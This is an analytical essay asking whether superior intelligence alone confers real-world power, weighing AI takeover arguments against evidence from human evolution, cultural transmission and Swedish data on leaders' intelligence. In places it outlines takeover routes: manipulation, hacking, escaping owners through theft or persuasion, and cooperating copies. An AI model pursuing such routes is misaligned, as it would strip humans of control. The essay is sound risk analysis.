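# Does superior intelligence alone give real-world power?

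## The claim, its critics and what the words mean

The fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could take control of the world from humans rests on several independent claims. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in the newsletter Understanding AI, separates three: people are on a path to building machines more intelligent than themselves, those machines will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make sure they use it for good. People outside the AI industry mostly argue about the first claim, and people inside it about the third. The reviewer thinks the weakest is the second, which amounts to saying that a mind far more intelligent than humans would come to dominate them, whatever it started with.

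Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) reconstructs this step in more detail ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or something as bad). On the usual account, superhuman AI might destroy humanity quickly, through exceptional skill at scheming and designing technology, or it might win slowly, because power and resources keep flowing to the more intelligent party. Both routes assume that an advantage in intelligence eventually outweighs other advantages, and Grace knows of no good reason to assume this.

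### A definition that settles the question too early

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel adds that, by this definition, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

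Defining intelligence as success at getting what one wants creates a bigger problem than the odd ranking. It makes "more intelligent agents end up with more power" true by definition, so no election, conquest or experiment could count against it. The claim would also give no reason to worry about a machine that excels at mathematics, because the machine would not count as intelligent until it had already got what it wanted.

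The same difficulty came up in an earlier exchange about *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the fullest early case that a superintelligent machine could take over. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) argued that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of AI takeover, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that this either overstates Bostrom's view or, if "intelligence" is a name for one kind of power, is trivial. Yet MIRI then used the word to mean the kind of power that does not depend on an agent's strength or surroundings, so its own definition only partly avoids the difficulty.

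Defining intelligence narrowly, as skill with abstract concepts and rotated shapes, avoids the trap and makes intelligence testable. But its link to power then looks doubtful, since, as Patel remarks, physicists do not run the world. People who believe in the link usually prefer a wider definition. Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*, counts creativity, social intuition and wisdom along with book learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), define intelligence by the work it does. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's companion site, divides that work into predicting what will happen and steering events toward a chosen outcome.

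Prediction is easy to measure apart from worldly success. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, whatever their position in the world. Someone who gave an 80 percent chance of a blue sky scores ln 0.8, about −0.22, if the sky is blue, and ln 0.2, about −1.61, if it is not. Steering events toward a chosen outcome is harder to measure separately, because success also depends on resources. The chess program Stockfish steers a board toward checkmate better than any human, and its wins are evidence of skill because both sides start with the same pieces. A general who wins with three times the enemy's troops has also steered events where he wanted them, but his victory is weak evidence of skill.

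The two words therefore need definitions that allow someone to have one without the other. *Intelligence* is best defined as the ability to model the world, reason, plan and learn, measured separately from what its owner gets done. *Power* is the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants, including against resistance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, define power as the ability to modify one's environment. That definition leaves out resistance, which matters because a takeover is a contest, and someone can modify the environment without defeating anyone, as a farmer does by draining a marsh.

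A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition does not include power, so one can believe that superintelligence is coming and still doubt that it would rule. Persuasion and strategy are cognitive tasks, so by definition a superintelligence would be better at them than any human, but how much anyone can achieve with them remains an open question. Test scores do not help much to settle it. Bostrom, quoted by MIRI, points out that an AI with an IQ of 6,455 might be very good at IQ questions and at little else.

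### Three versions of the claim

The strong claim is that a large enough lead in intelligence gives dominance from almost any starting position. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to it. According to the published description of their book, superintelligences would crush humanity as easily as chess programs crush the best human players. Their explanation of how a program on a computer could get hold of anything physical relies partly on biology. A review in Understanding AI quotes their "best wild guess" that a superintelligence would need less than a week to crack the secrets of DNA. They describe trees as self-replicating factories that turn air into wood, and infer that a mind with a deep enough grasp of biochemistry could build such factories for its own purposes. Knowledge would then make up for the missing material resources. The reviewer finds this hard to reconcile with the book's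 early chapters, which describe some grown systems as too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict in detail. If living things are like that, a superintelligence would have to run experiments, which are slow.

*Superintelligence 8*, Grace's notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, summarizes his argument that humans succeeded because slightly expanded mental faculties allowed better cultural transmission, so substantially greater intelligence would bring extreme power. Grace doubts this, because the decisive improvement may have been in storing and communicating information rather than in general intelligence. Bostrom lists "superpowers" that would matter for a takeover, including strategizing, social manipulation, hacking and improving one's own intelligence, and a system strong in one could use it to acquire others. The end point is what he calls a decisive strategic advantage,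 which *Machine Smart*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes as being able to neutralize all rivals and consolidate power as a "singleton", a single agent in control of humanity's future.

Davis took all this for a belief in "virtual omnipotence". MIRI objected that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful. MIRI is right on this point, because dominance only requires beating the opposition. But *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reconstruction of the book's argument, includes the premise that the system has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring all resources on Earth under its control. The critics mostly dispute how the system would get the physical means.

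The conditional claim is that a large lead in intelligence gives dominance if the agent also starts with ordinary access to money, networks, computing power or helpers. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, illustrates what "ordinary" might cover. Amodei imagines a system without a body that can act on the internet, direct people, order materials and operate existing robots and laboratory equipment. A remote employee with a company credit card can already do most of this. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, goes further and drops the requirement of a lead in intelligence. Karnofsky argues that even AIs at merely human level could defeat humanity if they came to rival it in population and resources. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying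 to bring down civilization over the internet. The AIs' power in that scenario comes mostly from their numbers, so the scenario is weak support for the idea that intelligence as such confers power.

The input view holds that intelligence is one of several inputs to power, and that its returns fall when the others are scarce. Patel's position is close to this. He argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate, and that Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. Patel does not deny that a machine could have a politician's skills and drives, but he thinks training a system to write excellent code is a poor way to produce them. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by normal capitalist means. In the New Atlantis essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), Adam Elkus treats intelligence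 as potential power that its owner must turn into actual power despite what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction, the many practical obstacles to carrying out a plan. His example is Putin's plan for invading Ukraine, which depended on subordinates who told him what he wanted to hear.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about capability and power rather than "intelligence". They see two causal steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising without limit, but think people can block the first step by withholding power from capable systems. Believers in the takeover argument are pessimistic about blocking that step and focus on giving a powerful system the right goals. The two sides disagree about whether people grant power or a clever enough agent takes it.

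### What "alone" leaves out

"Alone" means with no head start in allies, authority or material resources (people, weapons, money, energy, machines, computing hardware). A program still needs a computer and electricity to think, and some channel to the outside, if only a conversation with its operator, to have any effect. The strong claim is that an intelligence that starts with only these will acquire the rest.

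Copying makes the boundary less clear. A reader replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined thousands of near-identical instances of one model cooperating on shared goals. Such a system would supply its own allies, which no human schemer can do. But every copy still runs on hardware that someone owns and pays to power, so a takeover by ten thousand copies would mainly support the conditional claim, unless the system began as one copy and used its intelligence to obtain the hardware.

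### Returns and headroom

*Returns to intelligence* are how much more an agent achieves with each gain in intelligence, with everything else held fixed. They can rise, as in a pub quiz with a single prize, where moving from twentieth place to tenth wins nothing but moving from second to first wins the prize. They can diminish, as when a few minutes spent planning the order of errands may save an hour, but a whole afternoon of planning would save perhaps two minutes more. They can also reach a cap, as when a cook has only one egg and can make only a one-egg omelette, however clever the cook is.

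*Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Tic-tac-toe, Grace's example, has none, because people already play it perfectly. Mental arithmetic had a lot, as one might have guessed before calculators existed, because people can keep only a few digits in their heads. Complexity can also remove headroom. Grace doubts that AI can predict the weather much further ahead than humans can, because chaotic systems limit everyone. Even where there is headroom, better performance may not change the outcome. If automated prosecutors and automated defence lawyers both far outperform any human, verdicts may stay much the same.

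The AI researcher François Chollet suspects that intelligence in general is near a cap. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, quotes him comparing further gains to "making the ball rounder", whereas most people imagine a tower getting taller. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect little room for improvement in forecasting and persuasion. Smith thinks individual minds may be near a cap but still expects large gains from AI, because computers can run many copies at once, take in large amounts of sensor data and use patterns too diffuse for a person to grasp. He credits these gains to computer-like abilities rather than raw intelligence. But finding diffuse patterns is a way of modelling the world, so it would count as a gain from intelligence on the definition above.

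### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the strong claim needs five premises.

1. AI can exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, by a wider margin than separates any human from another.
2. The tasks that decide who holds power, such as strategy, persuasion and the design of technology, have ample headroom.
3. Better performance at those tasks keeps producing more control over outcomes, even while other inputs are scarce.
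4. The system can convert its cognitive advantage into the allies, authority and material resources it lacks.
5. It can do this before its opponents, including people with AI systems of their own, stop it.

If all five premises hold, a large enough lead in intelligence gives dominance from almost any starting position. The conditional claim depends much less on premise 4, because it assumes the access, but it still needs premise 5. Defenders of the input view mostly attack premises 3 and 4.

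Davis and MIRI disagreed about speed, which bears on premises 1 and 3. Davis wrote that a machine that runs ten times faster only saves time, since the slower one can do anything the faster one can if people are willing to wait. MIRI answered that saving time is the worry, because scientist AIs thinking a million times faster than humans would get through about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. It also conceded that if a discovery requires a giant particle accelerator, the time needed to build the accelerator may limit how quickly the discovery is made.

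Grace thinks people often use the wrong standard to judge premise 1. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can get drinks from across the oceans because of other people's accumulated discoveries and coordination. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. A system somewhat smarter than a person should therefore not be expected to out-invent a society. This argument depends on how much AI capability there is. Grace writes that AI systems amounting to slightly more than one von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million present-day civilizations probably could. She also guesses that AI would be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, which weakens her own objection.

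Grace's objection to premise 4 seems harder to answer. She imagines two agents, Charlotte and David, and considers two theories. The first is that if Charlotte has more overall control than David today, her share will be even larger tomorrow. The second is that if Charlotte is only more intelligent, she will end up ahead even though David has more of everything else. Grace sees no theoretical reason to expect either, and the strong claim needs the second. In an ordinary economy, an AI's owners may well sell its work and keep the proceeds, so the AI could be extremely productive for years and accumulate nothing. A defender of the strong claim has to explain how the AI escapes that arrangement, by theft, persuasion or some new technology, and each of these leads back to premises 2 and 3.

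Understanding AI uses the chess comparison to argue against premise 5. A person playing against a chess engine has about an even chance if they run a copy of the same engine and play its moves. On this view, the outcome depends on whether the best AI can outwit humans advised by the second-best. That in turn depends on how far ahead the best AI is and whether the other systems will help the humans.

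### Evidence from smaller gaps

Much of the evidence compares people with other people, but the claim is about a gap larger than any between humans. A weak link between intelligence and power among humans could mean that the link is weak everywhere, or that humans are too alike for it to show. MIRI argues that there is no special reason for the gap between advanced AI and humans to resemble the one between Einstein and an average person. Grace replies that the human range is not so narrow. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results, she puts the best players about 2,000 points above the worst, while amateur play is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above random moves. The second figure rests on guesses from an online forum, and chess is only one skill, so her reply makes human comparisons somewhat more informative but not decisive. Comparisons across wider gaps have other problems.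 Animals differ from humans in much besides intelligence, and chess programs win under fixed rules that their opponents have agreed to.

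## Comparisons between humans and other animals

Chimpanzees are stronger and faster than people, yet people control the future of chimpanzees. Clearer Thinking's *Why don't chimps run the world?* (2023) credits this to human intelligence, learning and coordination, and asks whether humans might end up in the chimpanzees' position once machines are better at all three. Yudkowsky has used the same comparison in answer to Chollet. It is the most common argument for the strong claim. The first step is that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. The second step extrapolates from this that machines more intelligent than humans would dominate humans.

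### Brains came first and power came later

In *Better without AI*, David Chapman disputes the claim that intelligence alone gave humans their power. He writes that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that gave them much power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, the gradual build-up of useful practices as people copy one another. He adds that the Industrial Revolution almost certainly did not come from a rise in innate intelligence either. A reader quotes this passage under the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*.

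In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly criticize a familiar diagram that ranks species by intelligence and puts AI far beyond humans. They doubt that a single scale can capture intelligence across species and think the diagram should show power instead. They argue that ancestral and modern humans differ little in biology, so knowledge and technology must explain why only modern humans can alter the planet's climate. In that sense, they say, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their pre-technological ancestors.

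Chapman's dates are too late. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015) point out in *Cultural Evolution* that human foragers had spread across the globe long before farming and were more successful ecologically than any other mammal. In *Joseph Henrich*, a 2025 interview with the Harvard evolutionary biologist, Patel cites genetic work indicating that a group of perhaps 10,000 people or fewer in the Near East began to spread across Eurasia about 70,000 years ago, and that most of the ancestry of people in Eurasia today comes from that group. But our species was already well over 100,000 years old by then, and Henrich says the DNA shows no obvious big change that would explain the expansion. So the objection still holds if human power began to rise 70,000 years ago instead of a few thousand.

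The Neanderthals, who had larger brains than modern humans, were among the people displaced in that expansion. They lived in small groups, and *On the antiquity of language* estimates that their population in Europe was about a tenth that of the modern humans who followed. Henrich suggests that the modern humans may have been less able individually. This is possible, but brain size is a poor guide to ability (Henrich puts its correlation with IQ among living people at only 0.24), and nobody knows what advantage the expanding group had, though bows and arrows are one candidate.

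The spread of the Inuit into Dorset lands is a clearer case, because both peoples were modern humans. The Inuit moved from northern Alaska across the Arctic to Greenland. They had bows, dog sleds and boats, and customs that kept distant communities in touch. The Dorset had no bows. Henrich thinks they probably once had better technology, but lost it as they scattered and their languages diverged.

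### What people can do without inherited knowledge

Individual intelligence may not be enough to keep people alive in an unfamiliar place. Henrich has collected cases of European explorers who were stranded with the equipment of their day and starved where foragers had lived for thousands of years. In one Australian case, the expedition's camels escaped and did fine, because camels can smell water from a mile away and have guts that detoxify what they eat. Humans have lost much of this physical ability and depend on techniques they learn from others.

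Those techniques can work without anyone understanding them. Bitter cassava contains cyanide. Rinsing removes the bad taste, but the poison still builds up over years unless the cook follows a long series of further steps, which peoples in South America had worked out. When the plant reached Africa without this method, people processed it badly and fell ill. Researchers who asked Hadza hunters in Tanzania about the bows they made found that the hunters understood some of the mechanics but not the compression of the wood, and had never tried another design.

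The explorers are good evidence that an ordinary human brain does not give people survival skills whenever they need them, but weaker evidence about what a much better brain could do. Henrich chose cases in which explorers failed, and the starving men had little time to experiment.

Researchers have tested young children to try to measure learning from others separately from reasoning about objects. In 2007, Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees with an average age of ten, and orangutans. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the children and chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks about the physical world, but the children did far better than both ape species on the social tasks. This fits the idea that humans' main advantage is in learning from each other.

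However, the test may be too blunt to support this. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, and to their surprise the monkeys scored largely like apes. If the test barely separates baboons from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence about general reasoning. The toddlers also had most of their mental growth ahead of them. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* reviews other studies in which children did better on physical tasks too. Children were also more willing than chimpanzees to drop a solution they had learned for a more efficient one.

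### Tasmania and the size of the group

Henrich calls a population that shares and improves its knowledge a "collective brain", and thinks its size and connections matter more than its members' talent. His best-known example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Over the following millennia, its people lost some of their skills and tools.

His 2004 model of the loss is simple. Everyone in a generation of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary, by an amount β, and a few turn out better than the original. The skill of the best practitioner then changes in each generation by, on average,

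−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

A large population is more likely to contain a lucky copy. If α is seven times β, skill holds steady in a population of about 620 learners, grows in a larger one and decays in a smaller one. Each doubling of the population adds only 0.69β to skill per generation.

Critics have disputed both the model and the facts it explains. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* reports the anthropologist Dwight Read's objection that some small populations maintain highly complex technologies, and Bentley and O'Brien's objection that the effect of population size shrinks under more realistic assumptions. Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, argue that the model works only if some individuals have implausibly high skill. They take more seriously the idea that people make elaborate tools where failing to find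 food is a serious risk. The loss itself may also be smaller than it sounds, since the Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools but went on to make more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes, according to a review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*.

Comparisons across societies have given mixed results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. They acknowledge that earlier tests had conflicted. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* mentions an analysis of hunter-gatherer societies that did not support this link. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for any general law about population size.

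Experiments allow more control than field studies, but their results also conflict. Muthukrishna and colleagues taught people a complex knot-tying task in chains. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, newcomers learned from either one predecessor or five, and skill built up much better with five. A separate team got a similar result with fishing nets. "It's better to be social than smart," Henrich said in a news report carried by the History News Network. In an experiment with paper planes, however, flight distance improved over the generations when each person saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four, possibly because the extra planes overloaded their memory.

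Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, asked whether groups do better only because they put in more hours. Their 570 participants combined simple items into tools, then used the tools to make virtual totem poles that earned points. Some played alone for four 25-minute sessions on separate days and kept a record of their own discoveries. Others played in chains of four, where each new player received the previous player's record. The rest played in groups of two or four and could read each other's records as they played.

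Scores rose along the chains and with group size, as in earlier work. But when total playing time was equal, people who played four sessions alone clearly beat both the chains and the groups. After three sessions, they needed 3.2 minutes to rebuild what they already had, while people who inherited a stranger's record needed 8.7 minutes. Group members also duplicated each other's work. The chance that a combination was new to the group was 45 percent in pairs and 34 percent in groups of four.

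This hardly affects the historical argument, because no human lives as long as a society, but it matters more for AI. Having many minds gives a society more working time, among other benefits, but some of that time is lost in passing knowledge on. A machine that kept its own records and never retired would avoid part of that loss.

### Intelligence behind the culture

A defender of the chimpanzee argument can accept most of this and still ask why chimpanzees did not build up a culture of their own. Vinding (2020) concedes in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, an essay against the analogy, that any educated human can learn a good deal of physics and no chimpanzee can. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues describe a feedback loop between brains and culture. As a group accumulates useful knowledge, evolution favours brains that are better at learning and storing it, which lets more knowledge accumulate.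 On this account, the roughly threefold growth of the brain in the human lineage is partly a cause and partly a result of culture.

Some researchers think cumulative culture may depend less on special human cognition. Baboons, pigeons and the Japanese monkeys of Koshima have all shown hints of it, and *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises the possibility that accumulation follows from social transmission itself. But no other animal has developed anything close to a bow and arrow, so some difference in ability must still explain much of the gap between humans and other animals.

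That difference would count as intelligence under the definition used here, which includes the ability to learn. Chapman, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the later growth of human power did not come from an increase in brainpower. But their evidence compares periods when human brains were roughly the same and technology differed, so it cannot show that brains were unimportant. Brains and culture probably multiply each other's effects, since a human brain without culture achieves little and a chimpanzee surrounded by human culture does not achieve much more. The objection does refute the idea that one clever individual could rise to power just by thinking.

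Vinding mostly argues against extrapolating from humans and chimpanzees to AI and humans. Humans have symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next, and chimpanzees have neither. He calls these steps from zero to one, which can happen only once. An AI could refine physics or harvest more energy, but it could not repeat the step from no physics to some. He adds that humans, unlike chimpanzees, have general tools such as economics and game theory for understanding minds more capable than their own.

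Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison provides a good reply to this. Foragers of 20,000 years ago already had language and cumulative technology. If modern humans have overwhelming power compared with them, then a huge gap in power can open without a wholly new kind of ability. An AI population that accumulated knowledge much faster than humans might open another such gap. Understanding an opponent in general terms would be limited comfort, since a chess novice can know exactly how the game works and still lose.

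Like Grace, Vinding uses chess to argue that the human range is wide. He puts a beginner at about 300 Elo points, notes that Magnus Carlsen peaked at 2,882, and cites an estimate of about 3,600 for the best possible play, which would leave little room above the best humans. By his own figures, though, a player 700 points behind would score only about 1.5 percent, so even that small an advantage can be enough to win a direct contest nearly every time.

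### What an AI system would inherit

Early humans had to build up knowledge from nothing, whereas current AI systems start from the written record and absorb far more of it than any person could read. One commenter on the forum post about chimpanzees doubts that this makes the systems' learning ability superhuman. The commenter argues that even someone with the code and computing power to train a large language model in 1950 might have got little out of it, because there was no internet to train it on. That is a fair point about where the ability comes from, but systems trained today do have the internet.

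Copying may be AI's larger advantage. Patel suggested to Henrich that an AI can pass on everything it knows without teaching, that its population can grow with the available hardware, and that it might end up seeing humans as like the isolated Tasmanians. In Henrich's model, exact copying reduces α to zero, which removes the minimum population below which skills decay.

Henrich had no strong opinion but raised some doubts. Many innovations began as copying mistakes, and others came from chance meetings. Companies in Silicon Valley cite each other's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. A population of identical copies might lack that variety, and it might also not face the wars, pandemics and bad harvests that push human groups to change. He agreed that running many different variants could partly fix this. Engineers can add variation to a system on purpose,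 so these seem more like design problems than limits.

The harder difficulty is that human power also depends on things people have not written down. Grace notes that people also inherit knowledge through habits, direct instruction and objects. A factory's owner benefits from the intellectual work of its builders, even if nobody could now write all of it down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of what organizations know to stay out of AI training data, and expect societies to limit the experiments on people and institutions that would produce new knowledge. The cassava cooks and bow makers suggest that an explanation can leave out a great deal. An AI could learn some of this by working inside companies and laboratories, but only if people allowed it to.

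Grace also points out that a person's power depends on their place in society, including whether they have a job, money, legal rights and people who listen to them. An AI could know everything a president knows without having any of a president's authority. She argues that within a society, being cleverer mostly gets someone a larger share of technology that everyone else can buy too. An AI would need access to that technology to benefit, which supports the conditional claim much more than the strong one.

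Humans can also use rival AI systems, whereas chimpanzees could never use human inventions for their own ends. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with its help. That claim is too strong for fast contests such as chess, where they admit that the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

### One winning species

Humans and chimpanzees are only one case, so the forum post's author looks for others. Chimpanzees share their habitat with lions and leopards, which quite often kill them. The author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which smarter animals wipe out less intelligent ones or control the local ecosystem. This suggests that greater intelligence is of limited use against other animals until a species passes a threshold, after which it can accumulate weapons, shelter and stored food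 until no animal can compete. AI might pass a similar threshold relative to humans, but no one has shown that a second one exists.

It is also impossible to measure how much the brain contributed by itself, because several possible causes came together in one lineage. Henrich's explanation of why only the human lineage took this path includes a large brain, free hands, life in big groups for protection against predators, and a climate that began to change too fast for genes to keep up but slowly enough for parents' knowledge to stay valid. Elephants and killer whales have large brains and some culture, but neither has a body suited to making fire.

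The comparison shows that mental abilities, including the ability to learn from others, can eventually give a weaker animal complete dominance over stronger ones, which is enough to make the worry about AI reasonable. It cannot show how power grows with intelligence, because a straight line, a threshold and a plateau just above the human level all fit two species equally well. It also includes no example of a lone mind taking over. The human rise took many thousands of years and a great many people, and the chimpanzees were unaware of it.

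## Data on how intelligent powerful people are

Critics of the strong claim often say that the smartest people rarely rule. Patel, for example, remarked that physicists do not run the world. Checking this requires intelligence scores for people who hold power, but rulers seldom take intelligence tests. The best substitute is data from Sweden, where the armed forces tested nearly every young man for decades and researchers have since linked the results to the men's later careers.

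### Swedish politicians

Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) collected records for *Who Becomes a Politician?* on more than 200,000 candidates for municipal councils and the national parliament between 1982 and 2010. Test scores exist for men born from 1951 to 1980, about 90 percent of whom enlisted, mostly at 18. A written test covered problem solving and verbal, numerical, spatial and technical skills. A psychologist then interviewed the men with at least a middling result and gave them a leadership score based on their social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability.

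Both scores run from 1 to 9. One point is about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely a trait varies), or roughly 7.5 IQ points. Across the six elections from 1991 to 2010, the average cognitive score was 5.1 in the population, 5.6 among unsuccessful council candidates, 6.0 among councillors, 6.4 among mayors and 6.7 among members of parliament (MPs). The average mayor therefore had an IQ of about 110 and the average MP about 113.

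For 2011, the study also has scores for other professions:

| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful council candidates | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| MPs | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
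| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

The people in charge are well above average in intelligence, and their scores mostly rise with their rank. The main exception is that MPs outscore mayors, even though Swedes often regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary MP, since municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP. The critics are right, however, that the cleverest groups are not the ones in charge. Doctors outscore MPs by one point, and academics outscore mayors. Academics do much worse on the leadership score, which may be part of the reason they advise politicians more often than they replace them.

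Family advantages might produce the same pattern, if well-off parents pass on both good schooling and political connections. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared politicians with their own brothers. The politicians had clearly higher cognitive scores, and the gap was 70 percent as large as the one between politicians and the general population. The councillors' fathers also had almost exactly typical incomes for their generation. Individual ability seems to matter apart from family background, at least in a stable democracy where parties choose the candidates. A dictatorship may reward loyalty or ruthlessness instead. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Benjamin Edelman have used these Swedish figures in an argument about long-term planning.

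### Swedish chief executives

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) used the same tests in *Are CEOs born leaders?* to study 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median CEO of a large company (at least 1.3 billion dollars in assets) scored higher than 83 percent of men on the cognitive test and 92 percent on the psychologist's interview, and was taller than 74 percent. Fewer than one in five of these CEOs were in the top 5 percent for cognitive ability.

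Among Swedish men, cognitive ability predicted who became a CEO better than height did. The researchers found that the interview carried 58 percent of the weight in the prediction, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. They estimated that an extra centimetre of height helped about as much as 0.9 IQ points. Patel suggests that extreme power may be even less correlated with abstract intelligence than with height, which is wrong for Swedish CEOs. But Patel was talking about presidents and dictators, and nobody has comparable data on them.

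Lack of interest cannot fully explain why most clever people do not run anything. Many of the men with a better combination of traits than the median large-company CEO went into engineering, computing or medicine, but about 18,000 of them had chosen careers in management, more than a hundred for every large-company CEO. There are so few top jobs that nearly everyone with the ability for one has to miss out, and luck, contacts and skills that no test measures must explain much of who gets them.

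The three measured traits also don't explain much of what CEOs are paid. Large-company CEOs earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still earned 9.7 times as much after the researchers adjusted for those traits.

### A real effect that still leaves the cleverest out of power

In *Intelligence and leadership* (2004), Judge, Colbert and Ilies pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation rose to 0.27 when they corrected for range restriction. Leaders and their rivals have often already passed some selection for intelligence, so it varies less among them than among people in general, which makes it seem to matter less. Leadership was more closely related to how intelligent people seemed to others than to how they scored on written tests, perhaps because people assume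 that leaders are intelligent.

With a correlation of this size, the most powerful person in a large population is unlikely to be the most intelligent. Suppose that intelligence and power both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.3. In a million people, the most powerful person will on average be about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean for power. That person's intelligence will on average be only 0.3 × 4.86 ≈ 1.46 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of about 122. About 70,000 of the million would have a higher IQ.

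By the same calculation, the most intelligent of the million is 4.86 standard deviations above the mean for intelligence but, on average, only 1.46 above it for power, roughly the top 7 percent. So the most intelligent person will hardly ever be the ruler, even though intelligence helps a good deal. That person has about a 4 percent chance of being among the thousand most powerful, compared with 0.1 percent for someone picked at random.

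The data on Swedish CEOs are consistent with this. The figures in Adams and colleagues imply that about 145 of the 1.3 million men, or one in 9,000, were large-company CEOs. If these were the 145 most powerful men, their power would average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. Their median cognitive score is about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.24 between cognitive score and power. This estimate is crude because running a large company is only one kind of power.

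The smartest people therefore rarely rule, but this is only weak evidence against the view that intelligence brings power. Refuting that view would take a correlation near zero between the two, and the evidence indicates that the correlation is higher. However, a correlation of 0.3 doesn't measure how much power each extra IQ point brings, because it also depends on how much people differ in everything else. If everyone had the same wealth, contacts and ambition, the correlation would be much higher, even if each extra IQ point brought no more power than before.

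### Leaders who are too clever for their group

The calculation above assumes that more intelligence always helps to the same degree. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that a leader can have too much of it. In his model, people can follow a leader who is up to about one standard deviation more intelligent than they are, and anyone more intelligent than the leader is a likely critic. Let x be the leader's intelligence, in standard deviations above the group's average, and let Φ(x) be the share of the group below that level. The leader's influence is then the share who can follow, minus the share who can criticize:

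[Φ(x) − Φ(x − 1)] − [1 − Φ(x)].

This is greatest at x = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2. On this account, a group with an average IQ of 100 would do best with a leader whose IQ is about 118.

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested the idea on 379 mid-level managers working in 30 countries, 171 of whom had IQ scores. Subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated how each manager led. The researchers assumed that the average subordinate had an IQ of about 106, so they expected the ratings to peak at a manager's IQ of 124. The ratings peaked at about 120 and were falling by 128. The pattern held for eight of ten styles of good leadership. Contrary to the theory, very clever managers did not get worse ratings for bad leadership, such as neglecting their staff.

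A sample of 171 can include only a few people with very high IQs, so the downward part of the curve is uncertain. Selection may also distort it. If companies promote people who are either very clever or very good with others, the cleverest managers will tend to be worse with people than other managers, even if clever people in general are not. The study controlled for personality, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

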